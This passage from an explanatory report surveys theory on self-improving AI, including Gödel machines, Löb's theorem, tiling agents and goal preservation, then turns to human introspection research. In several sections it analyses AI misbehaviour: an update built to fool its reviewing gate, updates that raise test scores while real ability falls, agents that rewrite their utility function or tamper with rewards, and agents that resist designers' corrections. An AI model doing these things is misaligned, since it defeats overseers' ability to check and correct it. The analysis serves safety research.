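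$$[\![\omega]\!](d) = M(V(f_T(\omega))).$$

The output is a new program, which can do the same to itself and so produce a sequence of successors. Zhang and colleagues write a different equation, $\varphi_\omega \simeq \varphi_{M \circ V \circ f_T(\omega)}$, where $\varphi_e$ is the function that program $e$ computes. Taken literally, this describes a program whose behavior the modification does not change. Their description in words matches the program above, which does exist.

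The limit $T$ is necessary because simulating a program that never stops would otherwise take forever. But simulating $T$ steps takes at least $T$ steps, so when $\omega$ simulates its own improvement cycle, the record ends before the simulated copy finishes its own simulation. The evaluator can therefore grade shorter tasks but not a complete round of self-improvement.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this kind of program is complete, meaning it can turn into any other program through a finite series of rewrites. It can even replace the part that does the rewriting, by storing the replacement as inactive data, switching control to it, and then overwriting the old part. They infer that the program could rewrite any safety rule in its own code, and that something outside the program therefore has to enforce such rules.

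The proof relies on exhaustive search rather than an intelligent choice of changes. Its evaluator accepts everything, and its modifier tries all possible texts, shortest first, until the program holds the target text as data. For a target of 100 bits, about a dozen characters, it tries more than $10^{30}$ shorter texts first. The proof also uses an evaluator and modifier chosen for the purpose, whereas an actual program runs the ones it has and follows a single path. If its modifier always returns the text unchanged, the program never becomes anything else. A program also keeps a safety rule if its modifier never changes either the rule or the modifier itself. Completeness therefore describes what the architecture permits, and gives no reason to expect any particular program to get better.

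A second theorem goes in the opposite direction, from a system's ability to modify itself to its architecture. It concerns a finite system that can work out and make any edit to any part of itself, leave the rest unchanged, and still be able to do this afterwards, without being given its own code. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a system must contain a description of itself and a mechanism that reads and expands the description, as von Neumann's machine does. They consider the edit that changes nothing, which requires the system to write out its entire source. A finite text can't include a literal copy of itself as one of its parts, so the system must rebuild its source from a more compact description.

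### No perfect test for improvement

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a rewrite improves a program. This follows from Rice's theorem, because performance depends on behaviour. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study the same limit for a gate, an automatic check that must always accept or reject a proposed update. In their example, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a particular input, and scores 0 otherwise. The current program scores 0. The proposed replacement runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The replacement is therefore an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it.

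Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They add a concrete update that exploits the gate, as an AI system might if it had learned to predict its reviewer. They also show that adding randomness to the gate doesn't solve the problem. If a randomised gate made the wrong decision at most a third of the time, a program could work through every possible sequence of coin tosses, take the majority decision and get a perfect gate, which is impossible. Hiding the gate makes the bad update harder to construct, but the update still exists.

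A program can't escape these limits by rewriting itself, because the result is another program. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports a formal result that, under certain assumptions, no finite amount of internal revision moves a system to a higher class of computing power. The survey concludes that "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" are different claims. A system could still become enormously faster and more capable without leaving its class.

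### From the theorem to the threshold

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that there is an "introspection threshold", meaning that only a system able to model itself can keep improving without human help. Below this threshold, they propose, errors accumulate and self-improvement stalls or reverses. They use "introspection" to mean that a system simulates its own code, which counts as self-inspection in this report.

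The theorem about necessary architecture is the conjecture's main formal support, but it covers much less than the conjecture does. It applies only to systems that can make every possible edit to themselves, so it wouldn't cover a system that might improve for years by rewriting its scaffold and memory but couldn't change some other part. The proof also assumes that the system writes out its successor in full, whereas a program with write access to its own file can change one line and leave the rest as they are.

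A program can also work without human help and yet not be self-contained. The theorem excludes any system that gets its code from outside, which Zhang and colleagues regard as dependent on external support. But a program can read its own source file through the operating system without anyone's involvement. Almost any practical self-modifying program could get its code this way, and the theorem would not apply to it.

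The theorem also doesn't apply to a system that makes blind changes and keeps those that pass an outside test. Zhang and colleagues correctly reply that an outside reward can help a system choose among edits but can't give it the access it needs to make them deliberately. However, a system can improve without deliberate edits. They place blind mutation below the threshold, with the machines that can build only simpler machines. But von Neumann's machine is above his threshold, and its improvements come from random accidents to the tape.

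His threshold is a weak model in another way too. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, notes that the computer scientist Christopher Langton showed that a machine can reproduce without being able to build every other machine. Zhang and colleagues themselves observe that Langton's loops are far simpler than von Neumann's design because they give up this ability. The complexity a system needs therefore depends on how much it must do, and complete self-modification is a very strong requirement.

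The conjecture has some informal support, because language models that revise their own answers often stop improving after a few rounds. A poor self-model could explain that, but so could unreliable feedback. Zhang and colleagues also note that model collapse, a decline that occurs when models train on the output of earlier models, would affect even a system with a perfect self-model. They present their claim that current models fall below the threshold as an assessment of the models' architecture, not as a consequence of Kleene's theorem. They argue in part that because weights are numerical, a network's description of itself can only be approximate and its errors will build up. That may be true of a network that represents its own weights internally, but an ordinary program can copy the stored weights exactly any number of times.

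None of the theorems concerns speed, so a system could satisfy every formal condition and still take longer than the age of the universe to find a useful change. The conjecture may be right about some kinds of systems, but the mathematics so far doesn't establish it for AI in general.

### What can still be proved or tested

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from learning useful facts about a particular program. A programmer can prove that a sorting routine correctly sorts every list, or that a loop that counts down to zero will stop. A program can do the same for parts of itself. If it has written a faster memory routine, it may be able to prove that the new routine returns the same records as the old one for every request. It can do this without a method that works on all programs.

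Restrictions on the code make such proofs easier. Jones describes a tiny language without loops or tests, in which every program finishes within a fixed time. A program in this language can still reproduce its own complete text. Self-description alone therefore doesn't cause the limits, which appear only when a program can also carry out any computation. A designer could write the most sensitive parts of a system in a restricted language, but those parts could then do less.

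Testing also becomes dependable once it has limits. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can try every proposal if their number is fixed and there is a time limit for producing and for running each one. It will then find one that beats the current program on the test, if any does. With 1,000 proposals and at most a minute for each, this takes less than 17 hours. The update that exploited the gate now runs out of time and scores zero, because it would have to run the gate's whole procedure within its own short time limit.

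The gate guarantees a better test score, which may not be what anyone wanted. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the score rises every time while real performance falls. In an example with ten tasks, the original program can solve all of them, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task to count but leaves it unable to solve another, however long it runs. After five updates, the program scores 5 and can solve only those five tasks. None of the updates is designed to deceive the gate. A single test with a longer time limit would have shown that the first update reduced the number of solved tasks from ten to nine.

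## Proving that a rewrite helps and keeps the same goals

A proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, including cases that a test leaves out. A program that changed itself only after proving that the change helps would therefore avoid losses that a short test can miss. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program of this kind and called it a Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel.

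### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a machine that begins with a program in two parts. One part deals with the outside world, perhaps by steering a robot, and may do so badly. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for improvements to the whole program, itself included. The programmer also gives the machine axioms, which are statements it may use without proof. They describe:

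- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the contents of memory;
- the machine's own initial program, which it can contain in full, as the recursion theorem shows;
- the surroundings, as far as the programmer knows them, if necessary only as probabilities;
- the goal, written as a utility function, a formula that gives every possible situation a number;
- ordinary mathematics, including arithmetic and probability.

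A typical utility function is the reward the machine can expect from the present step $t$ until the end of its life at step $T$:

$$u = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right],$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$. The axioms can also put a price on computing, so that time spent looking for proofs counts against the machine.

The searcher in Schmidhuber's machine runs short programs that write proofs. Such a program can add a line to a proof by quoting an axiom, by applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or by recording what some part of memory contains. Recording memory is a form of self-inspection, but the machine does not record values that change while it reads them, such as the pointer to the instruction it is running. It can sometimes work out these values from its code.

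The searcher is looking for a rewrite together with a proof of what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite at } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at } t_1).$$

The time $t_1$ is slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. Once the machine has such a proof, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the searcher. The machine only has to show which utility is larger, without calculating either one. Suppose a rewrite would double the speed of part of the searcher and take a moment to install. A machine with years left to run may be able to prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without knowing how much reward the rewrite will bring.

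The target theorem is stronger than it looks, because if the machine doesn't switch, the searcher carries on and may find something better. Suppose rewrite A would add 10 units of reward but delete the searcher, which would otherwise find rewrite B, worth 50, an hour later. Waiting is then better, so the target theorem for A is false, and a machine with true axioms can't prove it. Schmidhuber concludes that any switch the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning that it beats waiting for any alternative. The same proof must also account for the rewrite's effect on all later rewrites, so the machine doesn't need a separate layer to improve its improver.

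This optimality is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial searcher. The machine isn't guaranteed to become the best possible program, or to ever find a rewrite. An optimal rewrite may not make the machine more capable. In Schmidhuber's example, the most rewarding course is to repeat one simple action forever as fast as possible, and the machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

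### Why practical systems dropped the proofs

Zhang and colleagues report that practical self-improving systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests. One reason is that searching for proofs takes so long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs and gives longer ones a smaller share. If the programming language has 10 instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets about one part in $10^{20}$ of the time. A computer that runs a billion steps per second would need about 3,000 years to give that program a single step. Schmidhuber proves that this delay is a constant factor that doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. He also points out that the machine can rewrite its searcher to be faster, though it has to find the first such rewrite with the slow searcher.

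The axioms are another difficulty. A programmer can describe a processor exactly, but a household robot would also need axioms about people, pets and wet floors. Schmidhuber replies that the axioms can express uncertainty, and that researchers regularly prove theorems about learning in uncertain environments. This is true, but the robot's proofs would be only as reliable as the probabilities in its axioms.

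Some improvements also can't be proved to help. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine has to ignore a rewrite if its benefit is one of them. Schmidhuber answers that people can't do much in such cases either. But people can try a change without proving that it helps, and nearly all progress with neural networks has come this way.

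In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, describe a system that uses tests instead of proofs. Its programs edit their own code and are scored on programming tests, as in the related Darwin Gödel Machine. The researchers found that a program's own test score can be a poor guide to its potential for further improvement. A Gödel machine would take that potential into account because its target theorem covers all later rewrites, whereas a system that relies on tests has to estimate it.

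### Löb's theorem and the successor

A mind that improves itself many times has to trust programs that don't exist yet. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied this problem with agents that agree to build very similar agents, which agree to build similar ones in turn, like tiles repeated across a floor. They found that the most straightforward design fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

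Let $T$ be a set of axioms that includes arithmetic, and let $\Box\varphi$ stand for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Löb's theorem states that

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves this statement, then the statement is true" only for statements that $T$ can also prove. This limits $T$'s ability to include the seemingly harmless principle that everything it can prove is true.

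The proof uses another of Gödel's results, that no consistent set of axioms of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. Add "$\varphi$ is false" to $T$ and call the result $T'$.
2. In $T'$, $\varphi$ is false, so $\Box\varphi$ must be false too. In other words, $T'$ proves that $T$ doesn't prove $\varphi$.
3. If $T$ doesn't prove $\varphi$, then adding "$\varphi$ is false" to $T$ causes no contradiction. $T'$ can follow this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
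4. By Gödel's result, $T'$ must then be inconsistent. Since adding "$\varphi$ is false" to $T$ leads to a contradiction, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

For example, suppose a program that controls a chemical plant opens a valve only after proving from $T$ that this is safe. It could replace itself with a faster program that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. Before switching, it tries to prove that the new program will open a valve only when doing so is safe. It can prove that the new program will open valve 7 only if $T$ proves "opening valve 7 is safe". To conclude that opening valve 7 is safe, it must also prove that if $T$ proves this statement, the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, it can prove that implication only if $T$ already proves that opening valve 7 is safe.

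The old program could therefore approve the new one by working through every valve decision in advance, but then it would gain nothing from the new program's speed. It can't give a general approval, even though both programs follow the same rule. It also can't adopt the principle that whatever $T$ proves is true. If $T$ contained that principle for every statement, it would contain it for "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem $T$ would then prove that 0 = 1.

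The obstacle arises when the new part will itself make decisions by proof. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent. If they are consistent, the machine can't prove that they are, so it can't use this assumption when it judges a successor that reasons from the same axioms. The obstacle doesn't affect proofs that only compare two pieces of code, such as an old and a new memory routine, because the machine doesn't have to trust what either will prove later.

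Some critics expect Löb's theorem to cause as little trouble in practice as Rice's theorem does. Defenders reply that a mind might modify itself a billion times, and if each modification had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, about a thousand would corrupt them. They see formal proof as the only known way to be more certain than that. This is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't settle whether Löb's theorem would obstruct the proofs a real AI needs.

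### Partial ways round

One way to avoid the obstacle is to give each successor weaker axioms, since Löb's theorem does not stop a program from trusting axioms weaker than its own. Let $T_1$ consist of $T_0$ plus the principle that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ add the same principle about $T_1$, and so on. A program that uses $T_{100}$ can then approve a successor that uses $T_{99}$. But each generation can prove less than the one before, even though the mind is supposed to become more capable. After 100 replacements, the last program uses $T_0$ and can't approve any successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but acknowledged that these only partly resolved the underlying puzzles.

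Any solution also has to work for successors that are cleverer than the program approving them. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) named reasoning about such successors after the writer Vernor Vinge. A chess beginner can't predict a champion's moves, because if she could, she would play as well as the champion, but she can confidently predict that the champion will beat her. Similarly, a mind has to trust its improved version on the basis of general facts, such as what that version is trying to achieve and how it makes decisions, without foreseeing in detail what it will do. Fallenstein and Soares modeled agents that rely on proofs because they knew of no better model, although they thought real agents were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs.

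Another approach is to give up certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. But a reasoner who knows all her own probabilities exactly runs into a paradox with the sentence $G$, "the probability that I give to $G$ is less than 1". If she gives $G$ a probability below 1, she knows that she does, so she is certain that $G$ is true and should give it 1. If she gives it 1, she knows that too, so she is certain that $G$ is false and should give it 0.

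In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed that the paradox disappears if the reasoner knows her probabilities to any desired precision but never exactly. She can then give $G$ a probability of 1 and be certain that this probability is above 0.999, above 0.999999 and so on, without being certain that it equals 1. Demski and colleagues add that the scheme is not computationally feasible. The result matters for any claim about "exact" knowledge of one's own reasoning, because in this case the exactness causes the contradiction.

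*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a program called a logical inductor, which a computer could in principle run. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it runs longer. For example, it might assign a 10% probability to the claim that a distant digit of π is 7, then move to 0 or 100% after calculating the digit. It treats the probabilities as prices for bets and adjusts them so that no easily computed betting strategy can make unlimited money while risking only a limited amount.

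Such a program comes to trust its later beliefs. Write $\mathbb{E}_n(X)$ for its estimate of a quantity $X$ on day $n$, and $f(n)$ for some later day. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_n(X) \approx \mathbb{E}_n\big(\mathbb{E}_{f(n)}(X)\big),$$

and the difference shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The program will not, for example, estimate $X$ at 0.3 while expecting to estimate it at 0.8 tomorrow.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that this condition alone is too weak for trust. A man might give a claim a 50% chance but expect to become certain that it is true if it is false, and certain that it is false if it is true. His later probability still averages 50%, but he doesn't trust his later self. Logical inductors also meet a stronger condition. When the program supposes that it will later give a claim a probability above 70%, it gives the claim roughly 70%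 or more now. Here, too, the program can access its future beliefs only with limited precision.

The guarantees apply in the long run, with no deadline, and Demski and colleagues note that the program's early beliefs can be almost anything. The guarantees also cover only beliefs, but a plant controller needs a guarantee that its successor will operate the valves well, which depends on how the successor turns beliefs into decisions.

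Demski and colleagues define trust as not preferring to modify another agent when given the chance. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. They prove that, under certain conditions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

The conditions are demanding. The agent must know, in general terms, the procedure it uses to make decisions, but that isn't enough. Each modification may change only one future choice and may not trigger other modifications. The agent must also value its future choice at least as highly as if it already knew what it would choose, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing the move.

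A further condition rules out cases where the agent's own choices fail to coordinate. In one example, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice and presses again. It earns $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it decides each press separately and expects its other press to be red, it presses red. It would earn more by modifying itself to always press green.

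A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, relaxes the condition about future choices. If the agent misjudges the value of its future choice by some amount, it may prefer a modification by at most that amount, so the argument doesn't amplify the error. But full trust requires the error to shrink towards zero for every possible modification as the agent learns. Learning may not be able to achieve this for permanent changes because, as Demski and colleagues observe, their consequences keep arriving indefinitely.

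### Would a mind protect its goals?

A successor may reason perfectly and still have the wrong goals. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would prevent this on its own, because it is more likely to achieve its goal if its future versions pursue the same goal. A machine whose goal is to plant trees would refuse to become one whose goal is to build car parks, because it can predict that it would then plant fewer trees.

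Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that the argument depends on how the agent evaluates the future. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest value.

Suppose that the agent plays one game per step and wins half of them, that a win is worth 1, and that it multiplies the value of each later step by a discount factor of 0.9. Without the edit, its future is worth $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$. After the edit it no longer cares about chess, plays carelessly and wins one game in ten, which is worth 1 by the original standard. By the new standard every step is worth 1, for a total of 10. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents by which utility function they apply and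 by whose moves they expect:

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects future moves from | Value with the edit | Value without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the new utility function | either version of itself | 10 | 5 | makes the edit |
| Ignorant | the present utility function | its present self | 5 | 5 | is indifferent |
| Realistic | the present utility function | its edited self | 1 | 5 | refuses the edit |

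The ignorant agent is at risk because it doesn't account for how the edit will change the way it plays. It may make the edit for no reason, or damage its own circuits by accident. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the realistic agent's initial way of choosing actions is optimal, every version of itself that it actually turns into will also act optimally by the original utility function. The designers don't need to forbid self-modification, so the agent can still make harmless changes such as speeding up its code. Schmidhuber's machine behaves much like the realistic agent, since it can change its utility function only if it proves that the new one is better by the old one's standard.

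Even if the theorem holds, people may be unable to control the agent. The realistic agent will not rewrite its own goal, but it may still tamper with the chess program so that it receives the reward without winning. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function and try to correct it, the agent will resist. If they arranged for its utility function to change as it learns what people want, it may modify itself to stop learning.

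### How small errors grow

The realistic agent always chooses the best available action, which no real system does. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied an agent that falls slightly short of this. They assume that the agent's choice yields at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ less total future reward than the best choice, with future reward discounted by a factor $\gamma$.

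Suppose that the agent chooses a modification that will cause a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$. Because of discounting, the loss counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the first step. The agent may overlook anything that counts for up to $\varepsilon$, so the only limit on the later loss is

$$\delta \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},$$

which grows exponentially with $t$ until nothing is left to lose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the future is worth at most 10. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the loss can reach about 0.1 after 22 steps, about 1 after 44 steps and the full 10 after 66. An agent that couldn't modify itself, and whose errors stayed within the same limit in every situation, would never lose more than 0.01 from any point onward.

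Errors of knowledge, by contrast, cause a loss that stays bounded however long the agent runs. In the same example, an agent that optimises perfectly but has a utility function that is off by up to 0.01 at each step loses at most 0.2. If instead its predictions about its surroundings are off by up to one percentage point, it can lose about 1.65. Such an agent never makes a modification that looks worse by its own nearly correct standards, so it does not drift further from them.

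Tětek and colleagues calculate the worst case and say that a typical agent need not do so badly. They also assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody corrects it. By the agent's own discounted measure, the loss never exceeds $\varepsilon$, so it matters only to someone who cares more about the distant future than the agent does. Designers may well care more, because they often add discounting just to make planning easier. The result is therefore a strong objection to inferring from Everitt's theorem that a nearly perfect agent will nearly preserve its goals.

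### Goals that stop making sense

These theorems assume that a goal keeps its meaning as the agent learns. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers agents whose goals refer to things in their model of the world. When such an agent replaces its model with a better one, its goal may no longer be well defined.

Imagine that eighteenth-century chemists, who believed that burning objects release a substance called phlogiston, built a machine to minimise the phlogiston in the air. The machine then discovers oxygen and realises that phlogiston doesn't exist. It can still read its goal word for word, but it can no longer work out from the goal what to do. It might try to prevent fires, remove the gases that fires produce, or conclude that it has already succeeded. De Blanc argues that an agent has to resolve such a crisis before it can plan, and that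 designers need to give it a definite procedure for doing so.

Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by defining utility over the agent's actions and inputs, which keep their meaning whatever the agent comes to believe about the world. But an agent whose goal concerns its inputs has a reason to tamper with them, as the chess player might. A goal about the world gives less reason to tamper, but it may lose its meaning when the agent's theory of the world changes. A mind that improves itself will probably improve its model of the world too, so it can't avoid choosing between these two kinds of goal by reading its own goals more carefully.

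### Knowing a motive and controlling it

An agent needs more than exact knowledge of its motives to control itself. The ignorant agent applies the right utility function and calculates without error, but it may still ruin itself because it doesn't foresee how a modification will change its later actions. Correct prediction is not enough either. Everitt and colleagues note that a hedonistic agent would still rewrite its goal if it foresaw the effects on its behaviour, because it would judge those effects by the new goal.

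A mind may not even need explicit knowledge of its motives to preserve them. A woman offered a drug that would make her indifferent to her children can imagine the result and refuse, even if she can't state her values. She needs to foresee what she would become and react with the values she has now. Self-knowledge is useful mainly for the foresight, because she can't predict how a drug will change her behaviour without knowing something about what drives it.

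An agent that knew how often it made mistakes might modify itself more carefully, but Tětek and colleagues point out that its reasoning about those mistakes would be prone to the same errors.

How much a mind needs to predict depends on what it changes. It may only have to show that a new memory routine gives the same results as the old one to replace it safely. But if it changes how it learns or makes decisions, it has to establish general facts about a successor whose individual actions it can't foresee, and the available theorems need their least realistic assumptions for this case. The theorems also assume that somebody has written down the mind's utility function. People and trained neural networks have no such formula to consult, so we need experiments to find out whether they can learn their own motives at all.

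## Experiments on human introspection

Psychologists have found that people can be badly wrong about why they made a choice, but they can also describe their own decisions better than paid observers can. Far fewer experiments have tested whether better self-knowledge helps people change how they think.

### Explaining one's own behaviour

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the most famous case against introspection. It reviews experiments in which researchers changed people's behaviour and then asked them about it. In one, volunteers repeated a learning task that involved painful electric shocks. The experimenters told some of them the research was very important, and let others think the experimenter was merely curious. The volunteers given the poorer reason learned faster the second time and showed a weaker skin response to the shocks, as if they had persuaded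 themselves that the shocks weren't so bad. But they didn't rate the shocks as significantly less painful than the other volunteers did.

People can also change their minds without noticing. Bem and McConnell had students write essays against their own opinions. Students who thought they had freely agreed to write them moved towards the view in their essays. When the experimenters asked these students what they had thought a week earlier, the students gave their new opinion.

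In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments, shoppers chose from four identical pairs of stockings on a table. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but denied that position had influenced their choice.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour using everyday theories about what causes what, rather than by observing their own thinking. People find better fabric a more plausible reason for preferring a pair of stockings than the pair's position on a table. On this account, people are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, but an outsider could have guessed it too. For example, a man who says he left a party because of the loud music may well be right, but anyone else who heard the music could have given the same explanation.

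This predicts that observers will identify what influenced a person's judgment as accurately as the person does. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the prediction by having students read about a job applicant and then judge her, varying details such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The students' reports of how much each detail had affected them closely matched the guesses of people who had never seen the file. Both were mostly wrong, except about judgments of her intelligence. Critics objected to the statistical tests, and a reanalysis of the data found clear evidence that the students had some access to their own reasoning.

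The dispute led to little further work of the same kind. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called the 1977 article perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but knew of no experimental programme continuing it.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

A year earlier, Johansson, Hall and others had found a way to study explanations that had to be wrong. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that in three of the 15 trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead, and that participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time. After the experiment ended,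 70% were still undetected. Some participants justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

Researchers call this choice blindness. According to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, it has appeared in many later experiments, including some on consumer preferences, moral decisions and people's reports of their own symptoms. Researchers have also compared the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices, and found no significant difference in certainty, emotion or level of detail (*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*).

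Choice blindness is strong evidence that people can fluently explain a choice without knowing why they made it, or even that they didn't make it. It is weaker evidence that ordinary explanations are guesses, because a participant may have real access to her reasons when she is holding the photo she chose, and start guessing only when the experimenter has swapped it for another. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people covertly detect some of the swaps they don't mention.

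### Feeling that one understands

People also overestimate how well they understand things. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the experiments in which Rozenblit and Keil discovered the "illusion of explanatory depth" in 2002. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, and rated their understanding lower afterwards. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

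One explanation, from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Another is that people feel they know whatever they can easily look up. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives search engines and AI as examples of sources that can have this effect.

These experiments are about devices, but a person could make the same mistake about her own mind. She may know exactly when she gets nervous and what she does about it, and think that she therefore knows how her nervousness works. If so, her feeling that she understands herself is poor evidence that she can predict the effect of changing something about herself.

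### What two philosophers concluded

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people make large mistakes even about their current experience. Many people think they see most of the scene in front of them clearly. If they look straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, they are surprised at how near the centre of their view it has to be before they can identify it. Schwitzgebel concludes that people often know the objects around them better than their own experience of those objects. A defender of introspection could reply that the card test shows how little detail the eye picks up, which is a separate question from how the scene seems to the viewer.

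Peter Carruthers argues in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that the mistakes arise because people have one faculty for understanding minds, which evolved for interpreting others, and they also use it on themselves. It works from what a person can sense, including mental images and inner speech. She therefore has direct access to a sentence running through her mind, but has to infer what she believes or has decided, usually so quickly that the inference feels like observation.

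On Carruthers's theory, people should often know themselves better than observers do, because nobody else hears their silent speech. His disagreement with defenders of introspection is therefore partly about how people come to know their own minds, so an experiment that measures only accuracy may not settle it.

### When people get it right

In 1980 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that the accuracy of a report depends on when and how the experimenter asks for it. People can accurately say what is in their short-term memory while they work on a problem. Explaining their thinking afterwards is much harder, because they may have forgotten the steps and fill the gaps by inference. A woman multiplying 17 by 6 might say aloud "ten sixes are 60, seven sixes are 42, so 102". This is a good record of her method, but it doesn't reveal how she knew that seven sixes are 42,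 because that answer simply came to her.

Nisbett and Wilson gave a similar example of a person who immediately knows her mother's maiden name but can't say how she remembered it. The two sides agree at least that people can report the intermediate results of their thinking but not the process that produces each one. Later experiments also supported Ericsson and Simon's warning about delay, since people who gave their reports after a task forgot or invented a good deal.

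The best recent evidence for introspection comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). In its first experiments, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent. A table described each home by nine features, such as its size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards the participants reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers fitted computer models to the choices to estimate how much weight each feature actually had. If someone often accepted a bad kitchen to get a bigger home, for instance, the model gave size more weight than kitchen quality.

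The reported and estimated weights agreed closely. The average correlation (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship) was 0.80 in one experiment on homes and 0.86 in another. The average was 0.57 for choices between films, where participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had picked. About half the participants in the experiments on homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 when those participants were excluded.

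Participants knew less about how they had combined the features, for example whether they had considered how much bigger one home was or only which was bigger. Between 35% and 47% identified their whole method correctly, compared with about 17% by guessing. Experts had expected roughly this result but greatly underestimated how well people would know their weights. Of 147 decision scientists, only three predicted a correlation as high as 0.80, and the average prediction was 0.44.

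Morris and colleagues also tested the prediction about observers. They showed each observer all of one participant's choices and paid for accurate estimates of that person's weights. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the people who had made the choices. This is good evidence against the view that people know their own reasons only as an outsider would.

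The participants might still have used private information, such as a memory of hating a small rented flat, without introspecting. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, because participants with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Observers who resembled their participant in age, sex and similar respects did no better either. Carruthers could also accept the result, since a participant who silently says "too small" while choosing has evidence that the observer lacks.

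Even the most accurate participants could not have beaten every outside method, because the researchers judged accuracy by one such method, the fitted model. The experiment also gave introspection favourable conditions. The features were in plain view, all of them were plausible reasons for choosing a home, and the researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing. The researchers also did not secretly arrange the homes' positions to influence choices. Nisbett and Wilson would expect accurate reports under such conditions, but they would expect observers to be equally accurate.

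Participants' introspective accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Tests of reasoning and attention didn't predict it, and neither did questionnaires about how much insight people believed they had.

### Knowing when one is wrong

Confidence ratings are easier to check than explanations because the experimenter knows which answers are correct. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, separate several things these ratings reveal. Bias is a general tendency to give high or low ratings. A shy person may rate every answer low while knowing which ones are right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well the ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It tends to be higher on easy tasks, so researchers divide it by task performance to get metacognitive efficiency.

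Suppose a woman sees grids of letters and says whether each contains more Xs or more Os. Let $H$ be the share of X grids that she correctly calls X, and $F$ the share of O grids that she wrongly calls X. Her performance is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

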